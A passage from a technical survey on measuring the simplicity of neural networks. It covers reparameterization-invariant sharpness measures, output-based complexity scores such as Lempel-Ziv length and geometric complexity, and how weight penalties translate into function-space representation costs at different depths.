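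**Relative flatness** multiplies curvature by the size of the weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, began with ‖w‖² times the top eigenvalue or trace of one layer's Hessian. If a layer grows by a factor c, its Hessian shrinks by c², so the product stays the same. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) develops a finer version,

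κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · Tr(H_st), summed over all pairs of units s and t in the layer,

where w_s holds the weights into unit s and H_st holds the second derivatives that link the weights of the two units. Rescaling the layer's own units cancels in this formula. Rescaling the units that feed the layer may not. Suppose a single linear output has weights (1, 1) and receives the features (1, 1), with half the squared error as the loss. Then κ = 2 × 2 = 4. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 gives the same output, but κ = 1.01 × 101, or about 102. To obtain full invariance to rescaling, one can first divide each feature by its standard deviation over the data and multiply its weight by the same number. Petzka and colleagues offer another solution, the quadratic form w_sᵀ H w_s for each unit. In this example it equals the squared output, which is 4 both times, and they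 prove that no positive rescaling that preserves the function can change it.

**The Fisher-Rao norm**, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies a quadratic form to all the weights at once:

‖θ‖²_FR = θᵀ F θ.

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn from the model's own predictions. For a homogeneous network of order L, the product of the weights with the gradient of the output is L times the output. The squared norm is therefore L² times the average of ⟨∂ℓ/∂f, f⟩², where ℓ is the loss on one example and f is the output. This expression depends on the weights only through the output, so changing the weights without changing the function does not affect it, as long as L stays the same. Networks with ordinary biases are not homogeneous, so the formula does not hold for them. For regression with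 noise of variance 1, the squared norm is L² times the average squared output. In the example, L = 2 and the output is 1, so the squared norm is 4.

**Geodesic sharpness** deals with attention, where one can insert an invertible matrix between queries and keys or between values and outputs. Adaptive sharpness does not account for this, because the inserted matrix mixes weights as well as rescaling them. In an attention layer whose queries, keys and values are all as wide as its input, these symmetries make half of the parameters redundant, according to da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*. They treat all weight settings that such matrices connect as a single point and measure sharpness on the space of those points. The method has three steps:

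1. Choose a metric that the symmetry leaves unchanged. For queries and keys, one option gives a step (dQ, dK) the squared length Tr[(W_QᵀW_Q)⁻¹ dQᵀdQ] + Tr[(W_KᵀW_K)⁻¹ dKᵀdK], in which any inserted matrix cancels.
2. Discard the part of each step that only moves between equivalent settings, and keep the part at right angles to it under the metric.
3. Follow the metric's straightest curves, called geodesics, for a length of up to ρ, and record the largest rise in the loss.

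The invariance is exact for the symmetries built into the metric, if the matrices have full column rank. In practice, da Silva and colleagues add a small constant to W_QᵀW_Q and approximate the geodesics. With only the first-order term of that approximation, the method reduces to adaptive sharpness.

The next table gives each measure's value for the example function f(x) = x. The third column of numbers comes from splitting the unit with a = w = 1 into two units whose weights are all 1/√2, which also preserves the function. Measures with a radius use ρ = 0.1.

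| Measure | a = w = 1 | a = 0.1, w = 10 | Split unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 | 2 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.011 | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Relative flatness κ, first layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher-Rao norm, squared | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Geodesic sharpness, relative metric | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Geodesic sharpness, mixed metric | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

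The relative metric has squared length da²/a² + dw²/w². The mixed metric, which da Silva and colleagues also use, is w²da² + a²dw². Splitting the unit roughly halves adaptive sharpness but doesn't change the ordinary trace. Splitting it into enough copies would bring adaptive sharpness arbitrarily close to zero, so a measure that is invariant to rescaling can still be manipulated in other ways.

### Why invariance is not enough

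A measure of the function must be invariant, but invariance alone shows very little, since a constant is invariant too. The Fisher-Rao norm has the widest invariance in the table, but for regression it depends only on the size of the outputs on the data. A straight line and a rapid oscillation with the same average squared output get the same score. In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) obtain invariance to layer-wise rescaling by dividing the Hessian's eigenvalues by their sum and measuring how uneven they are. Multiplying every curvature in a layer by 100 does not change the result, so the measure cannot detect how sharp the minimum is overall.

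Invariant measures can also disagree. The two geodesic measures move in opposite directions when the unit splits, and they respond differently to the size of the function. Refitting the example to the point (1, 10), so that aw = 10, raises the value under the relative metric a hundredfold, to about 1.15, while the value under the mixed metric stays at 0.010. Da Silva and colleagues compare choosing a metric to choosing a preconditioner, a matrix that reshapes the steps of an optimizer. Treating the metric as a choice is reasonable for an optimizer, but it means that symmetry alone does not determine which of two functions is simpler.

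Further assumptions are needed to connect an invariant measure with generalization. *FAM* (2023) summarizes the theory behind relative flatness, which splits the generalization gap into two parts. The first depends on how well the training data represent the true distribution, and the second on how much the loss changes when the network's internal features are perturbed. Relative flatness describes the second part exactly at a local minimum, but only if small changes to the features never change the correct label. One cannot tell from the weights whether the data meet this condition. This may be one reason *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even adaptive sharpness often failed to track generalization.

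Opazo shows that a guarantee based on flatness can fail even on the training examples. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of individual examples cancel one another without being zero. For three identical inputs x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0, the best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input of a label-1 example to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.0023, more than 210 times the limit that a published certificate derives from relative flatness. The certificate omits the first-order term, and correcting for symmetry would not restore it.

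Practical approximations can also lose the invariance of the exact formula. The same certificate replaces the last layer's exact relative flatness with an upper bound that contains the norm of the whole weight matrix. Adding the same vector to every row of that matrix changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the exact value, but it can change the bound. In trained image classifiers, Opazo used such a shift to multiply the bound by 100, while no probability changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Computing the bound from the centred matrix restores the invariance.

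In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) use the Fisher matrix F as the metric and measure tr(F⁻¹H). This measure is invariant when F has an inverse, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that F has no inverse when a network has more parameters than the data can determine. In the example, F equals H and has an eigenvalue of zero. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal of F, but this makes the measure depend on the weights again. With a constant of 1, it is 0.67 at a = w = 1 and 0.99 at a = 0.1 and w = 10. Ahmed and colleagues use a diagonal estimate with such a constant and acknowledge that it is only approximately invariant.

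### Pairing sharpness with a norm

Another approach keeps ordinary sharpness but combines it with the weight norm. The generalization bound behind sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that penalizes sharp minima, has this form. As Kwon and colleagues present it, the test loss is at most

max L(θ + δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, plus h(‖θ‖²/ρ²),

where L is the training loss and h is an increasing function. The pairing is most useful for layers that feed batch normalization. Multiplying their weights by 10 leaves the function the same and divides their curvature by 100, so sharpness alone would suggest a much simpler network. But the squared norm of these weights also rises by a factor of 100. One can use a radius ten times as large without raising the worst loss, and ‖θ‖²/ρ² is then the same as before. The apparent gain in flatness disappears.

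Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, make the same argument for a bound on transformers. They observe that simple rescalings which lower sharpness often raise the norm, so sharpness and norm together are more robust than sharpness alone, though still not invariant to rescaling. At a = 0.1 and w = 10, the trace and the squared norm of the example network are both 100.01, compared with 2 for each at a = w = 1. The bound is valid at both settings but much looser at the first. Lintilhac and Shaikh's hand-built transformer also has equivalent versions with both a lower norm and a lower sharpness. Low values of both measures can therefore show that a function has a simple set of weights, but high values may only mean that nobody has looked for a simpler set.

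## How can simplicity be measured from a network's outputs alone?

One can run the network on a chosen set of inputs and score the outputs, for example by how well they compress or how steeply they change. Two weight settings that compute the same function get the same score because they produce the same outputs. Rescaling, reordering or splitting units therefore doesn't affect the score if the function stays the same, and neither does inserting a matrix into an attention head. The same is true of scores based on the slope of the output with respect to the input, because the outputs at nearby inputs determine the slope.

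Researchers mainly use five such scores: compressed length, frequency content, average squared slope, number of linear pieces, and the degree of a fitted polynomial.

### Compressed length

To compute this score, one lists the inputs in a fixed order, writes the outputs as a string and compresses it. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into phrases, each the shortest piece that has not occurred earlier. Up to a factor that depends on the string's length, the score is

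C_LZ(f) = number of phrases in f(x₁)f(x₂)…f(x_N).

The string 0101010101010101 has three phrases, 0 | 1 | 01010101010101, because everything after the second digit copies earlier text. The string 0110100010111001 has seven: 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0101 | 1100 | 1.

If the outputs are real numbers, one first has to round them. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, divided the range of outputs into ten levels. They also scored text from an untrained GPT-2, a transformer language model. They drew random weights, generated 100 tokens and averaged the score over 1,000 such sequences. Replacing the model's usual activation function with ReLU made the sequences more compressible, while tanh and sine made them less so.

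### Frequency content

A function on a grid of inputs can be written as a sum of waves. If f̃(k) is the coefficient of the wave with frequency k, the score is the average frequency, weighted by the size of the coefficients:

C_Fourier(f) = Σ |f̃(k)|·‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|.

Teney and colleagues used networks with two inputs and a 64 × 64 grid, which can detect frequencies up to 32 in each direction. The score stayed low for random ReLU networks however large the weights were, but rose sharply with larger weights for tanh, Gaussian and sine activations. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive number only scales the output, and the scaling factor cancels in the ratio. Their networks had biases, so this argument does not guarantee the ReLU result.

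An average frequency can hide differences between functions. A sum of equal waves at frequencies 1 and 9 scores 5, the same as a single wave at frequency 5. Teney and colleagues checked that the spectra of their random networks had only one peak, but those of trained networks may have several.

### Average squared slope

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define the geometric complexity of a network on a dataset D as

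GC(f, D) = (1/|D|) Σ ‖∇ₓf(x)‖², summed over the inputs x in D.

Here f(x) is the vector of logits, ∇ₓf(x) is the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries in that table. The software that trains networks can calculate these derivatives exactly. In a ReLU network the slope is constant on each linear piece, so geometric complexity is the average squared slope, weighted by the share of the data on each piece. If the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 3, the ramp has slope 1 on three quarters of them and scores 0.75. The bump has slope 1 or −1 on half of them and scores 0.5.

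Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, at different widths on CIFAR-10. As the width increased, both geometric complexity and the test loss showed double descent. Plotting the test loss against geometric complexity instead of width gave a rough U-shape, with some noise.

### Number of linear pieces

A ReLU network's function is piecewise linear, so one can measure its simplicity by counting the regions of input space on which it follows a single linear formula. The ramp has two such regions and the bump has four.

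The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to this count. A network with one input and one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units has 61 weights and biases and computes at most 21 pieces. A network with one input and ten hidden layers of two units also has 61, but it can compute 1,024 pieces on the interval from 0 to 1. It does this if each layer computes the tent function 2relu(x) − 4relu(x − ½), which folds the interval onto itself and so doubles the number of pieces.

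Practical methods for counting pieces often use the network's internal activations. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) records which linear segment of its activation function each unit is on, combines these records into a code, and counts how often the code changes as the input moves. This count can change even when the function does not. For example, adding the unit relu(x − 1) to the ramp with an outgoing weight of zero creates a third code, but the ramp still has two pieces. Correcting the count would require comparing the slopes on the two sides of each boundary and merging the regions where they agree.

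### Degree of a fitted polynomial

The effective degree proposed by Zhang and colleagues comes from polynomials fitted along straight paths between data points. Let t run from −1 to 1 along a path. The fit has the form

g(t) ≈ c₀T₀(t) + c₁T₁(t) + … + c_K T_K(t), with effective degree Σ k·|c_k|,

where the T_k are Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family that begins 1, t, 2t² − 1 and keeps the fit numerically stable. A normalized version divides by Σ |c_k|. To compare trained networks, Zhang and colleagues evaluated each path at 200 points, fitted polynomials of degree up to 40 and averaged 400 estimates.

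Measuring a function only along straight paths could hide some of its complexity. For example, the polynomial x² − y² has degree 2, but it is linear along any line in the direction (1, 1). Zhang and colleagues prove that the degree drops in this way with probability zero when the endpoints are drawn from a continuous distribution. The weighting makes the measure differ more from ordinary degree. Since t² equals ½T₀ + ½T₂, its effective degree is 1, the same as that of t.

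They also tracked effective degree during grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to predict new ones correctly. In a small transformer learning division modulo 97, effective degree rose during memorization, peaked near the point where the validation loss dropped, and then fell, while the weight norm rose throughout.

### What the scores still depend on

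These scores don't depend on which weights compute the function, but they depend on how one samples the inputs and records the inputs and outputs. Two such choices, shown in the table, are multiplying all the outputs by a positive number c and recording pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1.

| Measure | Outputs multiplied by c | Pixels from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity of the labels | Same | Same |
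| Average frequency | Same | Same, if the grid covers the same images |
| Geometric complexity | Multiplied by c² | Divided by 65,025 |
| Number of linear pieces | Same | Same |
| Effective degree of the logits | Multiplied by c | Same |
| Normalized effective degree | Same | Same |

A simplicity measure computed from a network's outputs can depend on which inputs are used. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo, 2023) describes a function that is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. If no data point lies between 0 and 1, the function's geometric complexity is zero, the same as a constant's. The choice of inputs also affects training. Zhang and colleagues raised a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8% by penalizing its effective degree, measured along paths between real photographs.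 When they used paths between images of random pixels instead, accuracy was 87.3%.

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant c leaves every predicted label unchanged but multiplies geometric complexity by c². Geometric complexity can therefore rise just because the network becomes more confident. Munn and colleagues correct for this using the margin, the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the highest of the others. Their bound on the test error contains the ratio of the square root of geometric complexity to the margin, in which c cancels. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, geometric complexity grew from epoch to epoch, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth.

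Normalizing can make a measure depend on a constant added to the function. The normalized effective degree of t is 1, but that of t + 9 is 0.1, because the constant enters the denominator.

Adding the same function to every logit can change geometric complexity without changing the probabilities. Logits of x and 0 give a score of 1, while logits of 11x and 10x give the same probabilities but a score of 121 + 100 = 221. Subtracting the average logit first would remove this problem. Scoring the probabilities would too, but the score would still depend on the scale of the logits, in a different way. If the difference between two logits is linear along a path, the probability follows an S-curve that gets steeper as the logits are scaled up.

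*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* argues that scores based on output changes cannot distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. The paper instead divides the network's sensitivity to the lowest frequency band of an image by its sensitivity to the highest, which cancels the scale of the outputs. The experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and replaced the ReLUs in its 50-layer image network with progressively smoother functions. The ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while a score based on total variation stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. In a 101-layer version, the ratio also rose overall, but less steadily.

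However, this ratio measures something different from C_Fourier. A network that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour is linear, and therefore very simple as a function, but it responds mostly to high-frequency detail in the image.

### Why penalties on weights lower geometric complexity

Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with three penalties, one at a time:

- the sum of squared weights;
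- a spectral penalty, which adds up the squares of each layer's largest singular value, the most that its weight matrix can stretch a vector;
- a flatness penalty, the squared length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.

Geometric complexity, measured when test accuracy was highest, fell as each penalty got stronger. The same happened in fully connected networks trained on MNIST.

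The argument for the weight penalty starts from the slope of a ReLU network. Near any input, the slope is the matrix product W_L P_{L−1} … P₁W₁, where each P is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that records which units are active. Dherin and colleagues reason that smaller weights will probably make this product smaller. Standard inequalities turn this into a guarantee for a network with L layers:

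GC ≤ ‖W₁‖² · … · ‖W_L‖² ≤ (‖θ‖²/L)^L,

where θ excludes the biases. For the ramp with both weights equal to 1, the right-hand side is 1. With weights of 100 and 0.01 it is 25 million, but the geometric complexity is still at most 1. A small weight norm therefore guarantees low geometric complexity, and a large one implies nothing.

The spectral penalty works through a similar bound. The product of the layers' largest singular values limits how steep the function can be anywhere. Geometric complexity is at most the square of that product, multiplied by the number of logits or input dimensions, whichever is smaller.

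For flatness, the argument has two steps. First, the gradient of the loss on an example is the prediction error times the gradient of the logits with respect to the weights. Keeping the loss gradient small therefore tends to keep ‖∇_θ f‖² small, unless the contributions of different examples or classes cancel. Second, a small change to the input has the same effect as some small change to the weights of a layer, so a network that responds weakly to its weights should also respond weakly to its inputs. Dherin and colleagues make this precise in what they call the Transfer Theorem:

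‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖∇_θ f‖² / (T₁² + … + T_L²),

where T_i depends on the weights and activations up to layer i. The penalty acts on the numerator, so it lowers the bound only if the denominator does not shrink just as fast. For the ramp at x = 1, leaving out biases, the numerator and denominator are both 2 when the weights are equal, and both about 10,000 when they are 100 and 0.01. The bound is 1 in each case.

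The same argument predicts that ordinary training settings affect geometric complexity. A gradient step of size h behaves approximately as if the loss included a mild flatness penalty, equal to h/4 times the squared gradient norm. In the experiments with SGD, larger learning rates and smaller batches did lower geometric complexity. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the effect of batch size was unclear.

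The experiments are stronger evidence for the link than for these explanations of it. ResNet18 uses batch normalization, so the argument from the product of matrices does not apply to many of its weights, and the fully connected networks are a cleaner test. The flatness penalty approaches zero for any function that fits every example, so it must work by steering the network during training. All three penalties may simply shrink the logits, which would lower geometric complexity even if the function kept its shape. The experiments did not correct for this.

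### Two classifiers that the measures rank differently

Suppose that two classifiers label 16 evenly spaced points on a line. Classifier A gives 0101010101010101 and classifier B gives 0001111100001100.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv phrases | 3 | 5 |
| Average frequency, excluding the constant | 8 | 3.4 |
| Label changes between neighbouring points | 15 | 4 |

A is simpler by compressed length, since "alternate" describes it completely, but by the other two measures it is as complex as a function on these points can be. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) uses the same alternating pattern to show that a very simple string can have maximum entropy, meaning equal numbers of zeros and ones. Such strings are rare among random ones, so *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) constructs them by repeating a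 short random string.

The ranking also depends on what the 16 inputs are, because that determines which inputs count as neighbours. If the same output strings are assigned to the four-bit numbers from 0000 to 1111, A outputs the last bit. Flipping one randomly chosen bit changes A's label 25% of the time and B's 37.5% of the time, so A is now less sensitive than B.

Frequency, polynomial order and compressed length were closely correlated across the random networks in *Neural Redshift*, so functions like A may be uncommon among those networks. The three measures could still disagree for networks trained on tasks whose answers change rapidly but regularly, such as modular arithmetic.

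### Costs and limits

Grids are practical only for a few inputs. With 64 points per dimension, two inputs require 4,096 evaluations and five require about a billion. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. Averaging the squared slope over the whole input space has the same problem. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) describes the usual solution of averaging over the training points, which is feasible but ignores how the function behaves elsewhere. For functions of limited steepness, Munn and colleagues bound the sampling error by a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of points, but the bound covers only new points from the same distribution.

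Exact slopes can be slow to compute, even at the training points, because the standard method needs a separate backward pass for each logit. When Dherin and colleagues penalized geometric complexity directly on CIFAR-10, they trained only one network per setting and had to stop before test accuracy peaked. Effective degree takes less computation, and its faster version raised the time per training epoch from 6.1 to 9.8 seconds.

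Compressed length serves as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the outputs, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. However, Lempel-Ziv compression finds repeated strings but misses other regularities. For example, it barely compresses the binary digits of π, even though a short program can print them.

Output-based scores also don't reflect how the network produces its outputs. A network of three units and one of three thousand get the same score if both compute the bump, although the larger one takes far more memory to store. The scores don't indicate how much error in its weights a network can tolerate, either.

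## When does a penalty on weights become a penalty on functions?

A penalty on weights becomes a penalty on functions when one takes its smallest value over all the weight settings that compute a given function. Researchers call that smallest value the function's representation cost:

R(f) = min C(θ), over all θ with f_θ = f,

where C is the penalty. For the ramp, no setting has a sum of squared weights below 2, so 2 is its cost under that penalty. Rescaling a unit only moves from one setting that computes f to another, so it cannot change the minimum over all of them.

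Training with a penalty looks for this minimum. We can minimize the loss plus λC(θ) over all weights in two stages, by finding the weights with the smallest penalty for each function and then choosing among the functions. All weights that compute f give the same loss, so the second stage minimizes the loss plus λR(f). *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) develops this idea for arbitrary models and penalties. It also extends R to functions that no finite network computes exactly, by taking the limiting penalty of networks that approximate them ever more closely.

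The equivalence holds at the global minimum. For any other weights, C(θ) is only an upper bound on R(f). Part of the gap closes at any stationary point of the penalized loss. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the unpenalized loss unchanged, so at a stationary point it must also leave the penalty unchanged to first order, which happens only if the unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. Weight decay therefore equalizes these norms, but other weights may still compute the same function with fewer units and a smaller penalty.

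Minimizing a weight penalty over all the networks that represent a function gives a measure that depends only on the function, but that measure may not be useful. In a two-layer network, splitting a hidden unit into k copies and dividing its output weight equally among them divides the unit's L2 path norm by √k. With unlimited width, the infimum of the L2 path norm is therefore zero for every function, so it cannot be used to compare functions.

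### The cost of a two-layer network

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, one can work out the cost of half the sum of squared weights, leaving out the biases. Take a unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a. Rescaling it by c changes its share of the penalty to

½(c²|w|² + a²/c²) ≥ |a|·|w|,

with equality when c² = |a|/|w|, which makes the two norms equal. Balancing every unit in this way turns half the sum of squares into the sum of the products |a|·|w|. The lopsided ramp has a product of 100 × 0.01 = 1, the same as the balanced one.

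What remains is to find the set of units that computes f with the smallest sum of products. Savarese and colleagues solved this for functions of one variable. If the network can be as wide as necessary, the cost is

R(f) = max( ∫|f''(x)| dx, |f'(−∞) + f'(+∞)| ).

The integral is the total change of slope, including the corners. The other term adds the slopes at the far left and far right.

Both terms are lower bounds on the sum of products. Each unit has one bend, of size |a|·|w|, so the sum of products is at least the total bending of f. Each unit also affects the slope of f only at the end it faces, so the sum of the two end slopes cannot exceed the sum of products. Savarese and colleagues prove that some choice of left-facing and right-facing units reaches the larger of the two bounds.

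| Function | Total change of slope | Size of the sum of end slopes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, relu(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bump | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Absolute value of x | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Straight line, x | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The weight penalty now ranks the ramp and the bump in the same order as total change of slope does. The straight line has no bends, but its penalty is twice the ramp's because a ReLU network has to build it from two units, as relu(x) − relu(−x). Many later papers add a linear unit whose weights are not penalized, which removes the second term of the penalty and makes the line's penalty zero.

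Savarese and colleagues point out that the result also depends on whether the biases are penalized. If they are unpenalized, moving the bump along the x-axis does not change its penalty. If the penalty included the hidden biases, the contribution of a bend at position t would be multiplied by √(1 + t²). The bump's penalty would then be 6.1 in its original position and 44 if it started at x = 10.

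Fitting data with the smallest penalty gives a simple function, but not a unique one. Joining neighbouring data points with straight lines always achieves the minimum, given suitable slopes beyond the outermost points. A smooth curve can achieve it too, because raising the slope from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether the function does it in one bend or in a thousand tiny ones. The two networks mentioned earlier could therefore both reach the minimum penalty, 4.35, with different functions.

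These results can also apply to training networks of finite width. Savarese and colleagues show that, with N data points, a network needs at most N + 1 units to reach the minimum. Any wider network therefore has the same function-space penalty, provided that training finds a global minimum.

### More than one input

With several inputs, a unit bends along a hyperplane (a line if there are two inputs) instead of at a point, so the cost depends on how much f bends along each hyperplane. In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) measure this with the Radon transform, which integrates a function over every hyperplane. With d inputs and an unpenalized linear unit, the cost is roughly the total absolute value of the Radon transform of Δ^((d+1)/2) f, where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each input. For d = 1,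 a hyperplane is a single point, and the formula reduces to the total change of slope.

The formula has some surprising consequences:

- A function has finite cost if all its derivatives up to order d + 1 have finite integrals in absolute value, so this guarantee requires more smoothness as the number of inputs grows.
- A smooth round bump of fixed height costs more the narrower it is, in proportion to 1/radius.
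- With two or more inputs, a typical piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region has infinite cost.

The pyramid relu(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) is an example of the last kind. Its creases stop at the edge of its base, but the crease of a single ReLU unit is an infinite line. A two-layer network can cancel the unwanted parts only approximately, and its weight norm grows without limit as the approximation improves. A network with a second hidden layer computes the pyramid exactly. The first hidden layer has four units, relu(±x₁) and relu(±x₂), and the second subtracts their sum from 1 and applies a ReLU. This network has nine weights of size 1, not counting biases.

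The infinite weight norm applies to approximation over the whole plane, so it might not matter for data in a bounded region. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) shows that a large difference between networks with one and two hidden layers can remain there too. For certain functions of pairs of points on a sphere in d dimensions, the weight norm needed for approximation grows polynomially with d with two hidden layers, but exponentially with one. Earlier proofs showed that a network with one hidden layer would need exponentially many units to approximate these functions. If one with a low weight norm could do so, a network with few units could approximate it and therefore the functions too, contradicting those proofs.

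The smallest norm penalty needed to represent a function is not directly comparable between depths, because its value depends on how one combines the norms of the layers. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also compare how much data learning requires. When training uses a norm penalty, learning these functions takes exponentially many examples with one hidden layer but only polynomially many with two. Any functions that can be learned from polynomially many examples with one hidden layer can also be learned from polynomially many with two.

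### How depth changes the cost

Deep linear networks show the effect of depth most clearly, because every depth can compute the same functions. A linear network with L layers computes x ↦ W_L…W₁x, which is multiplication by a single matrix A. If the penalty is the sum of squared weights divided by L, the cost is

R_L(A) = σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of A, the factors by which it stretches space along different directions. With a single weight per layer, this follows from the same balancing as before: L weights with product σ have the smallest sum of squares when each has size σ^(1/L). Mathematicians call the sum, raised to the power L/2, the Schatten quasi-norm with exponent 2/L.

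The next table compares two matrices. The first stretches one direction by 9 and flattens the other, and the second stretches both directions by 2.

| Depth L | Singular values 9 and 0 | Singular values 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 2.08 | 2.52 |

The second matrix is simpler at depths 2 and 4, but the first is simpler at depth 6. As the depth L grows, the cost approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is 1 for the first matrix and 2 for the second. So the same penalty can rank the same two functions differently in different architectures, even though the representation cost within each architecture doesn't depend on which weights compute the function.

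Nobody has found an equally explicit formula for deep ReLU networks. Ongie and Parhi prove that the cost for a depth-L ReLU network has the same general form, in that raising it to the power L/2 gives a quasi-norm, apart from functions with zero cost. A quasi-norm behaves like a norm, except that the size of a sum can exceed the sum of the sizes by a constant factor. They also show that for L > 2, with at least two inputs and two outputs, the average of two functions with cost 1 can have cost greater than 1. In a linear network of depth 4, for example, the matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each have cost 1, but their average has cost 2 × √½ ≈ 1.41. With one hidden layer, the cost of an average never exceeds the larger of the two costs.

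The choice of penalty matters as much as the depth. The network of ten hidden layers described earlier computes a sawtooth with 1,024 straight pieces, and the network's squared weights sum to only 382. The sawtooth has 1,023 bends, each of which changes the slope by 2,048, so a network with one hidden layer would need a sum of squares of at least 4.2 million, about 11,000 times as large.

Nakhleh and Nowak reach the opposite conclusion with a cost based on the L1 path norm. The sawtooth network has an L1 path norm of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. They prove that for ReLU functions of one variable, extra depth can lower this kind of cost by at most a constant factor that doesn't depend on the depth. A low-cost function of several variables also cannot oscillate rapidly along any straight line.

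They attribute the difference to scaling that compounds across layers. Doubling all the weights in an 11-layer network without biases multiplies the output by 2,048 but the sum of squares by only 4. The path norm grows by the same factor as the output, so it does not penalize steepness any less when it builds up across layers. The sum of squares is the relevant measure for ordinary training because weight decay penalizes it. The path-norm result helps show how much of the advantage of depth comes from compounded scaling and how much from the nonlinear units.

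### Formulas, circuits and programs

The penalties above measure geometric properties such as slope and stretching. In other architectures, the smallest weight norm corresponds to the length of a logical formula or a computer program.

In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) studies networks with discrete weights that compute functions of true-or-false inputs. These networks correspond one-to-one to formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which join groups of ANDs with ORs. For example, "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true" becomes (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂). Mingard shows that the smallest weight norm that can represent a function corresponds to the length of its shortest DNF formula, and that weight decay acts as a penalty on this length and significantly improves generalization.

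A simple construction makes the link plausible. Suppose each weight is −1, 0 or 1. A hidden unit can test one AND group by giving weight 1 to each input that must be true, −1 to each that must be false and 0 to the rest. For instance, the unit relu(x₁ − x₂) equals 1 only if x₁ is true and x₂ is false. Each input named in the formula adds 1 to the sum of squared weights, so the sum grows with the formula's length.

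Formula length measures a particular kind of simplicity. Parity, which is true when the number of true inputs is odd, has a very short program. But with seven inputs, its shortest DNF formula needs 64 groups that each contain all seven inputs, or 448 entries in total. A two-layer network of this kind therefore incurs a high penalty for computing a function that most people would call simple.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) describes a related theorem that Jacot proved in 2025 for residual networks, whose layers add their outputs to their inputs. For any real-valued function, the theorem relates the size of the smallest binary circuit that approximates the function to the smallest weight norm of a residual network that does so. It gives upper and lower bounds on one quantity in terms of the other, so the two need not be equal.

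Musat's own theorem concerns programs. It applies to looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly on a text that grows by one position per step. Looping lets a network reuse its weights, as a program reuses the instructions in a loop. In the sawtooth network, for example, all the layers between the first and the last have identical weights, and counting them once would reduce the sum of squares from 382 to 62. Each weight in Musat's networks must be a multiple of a fixed step δ and cannot exceed a fixed maximum size. Let N be the smallest possible sum of squared weights, divided by δ², among all such networks that compute f. Then

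N ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f and the symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The proof has two directions. One turns a network into a short program, which shows that N cannot be much smaller than K/log K:

1. Every nonzero weight has size at least δ, so the network has at most N nonzero weights.
2. Remove all units that have no nonzero incoming weights. The remaining weight matrices have at most about N rows and columns.
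3. List the nonzero weights. Giving the column of each one takes about log₂ N bits. The row counts and the values take a number of bits proportional to N.
4. Add a program of fixed length that simulates the network from this list.

The total is about N log₂ N bits, and K(f) cannot exceed it.

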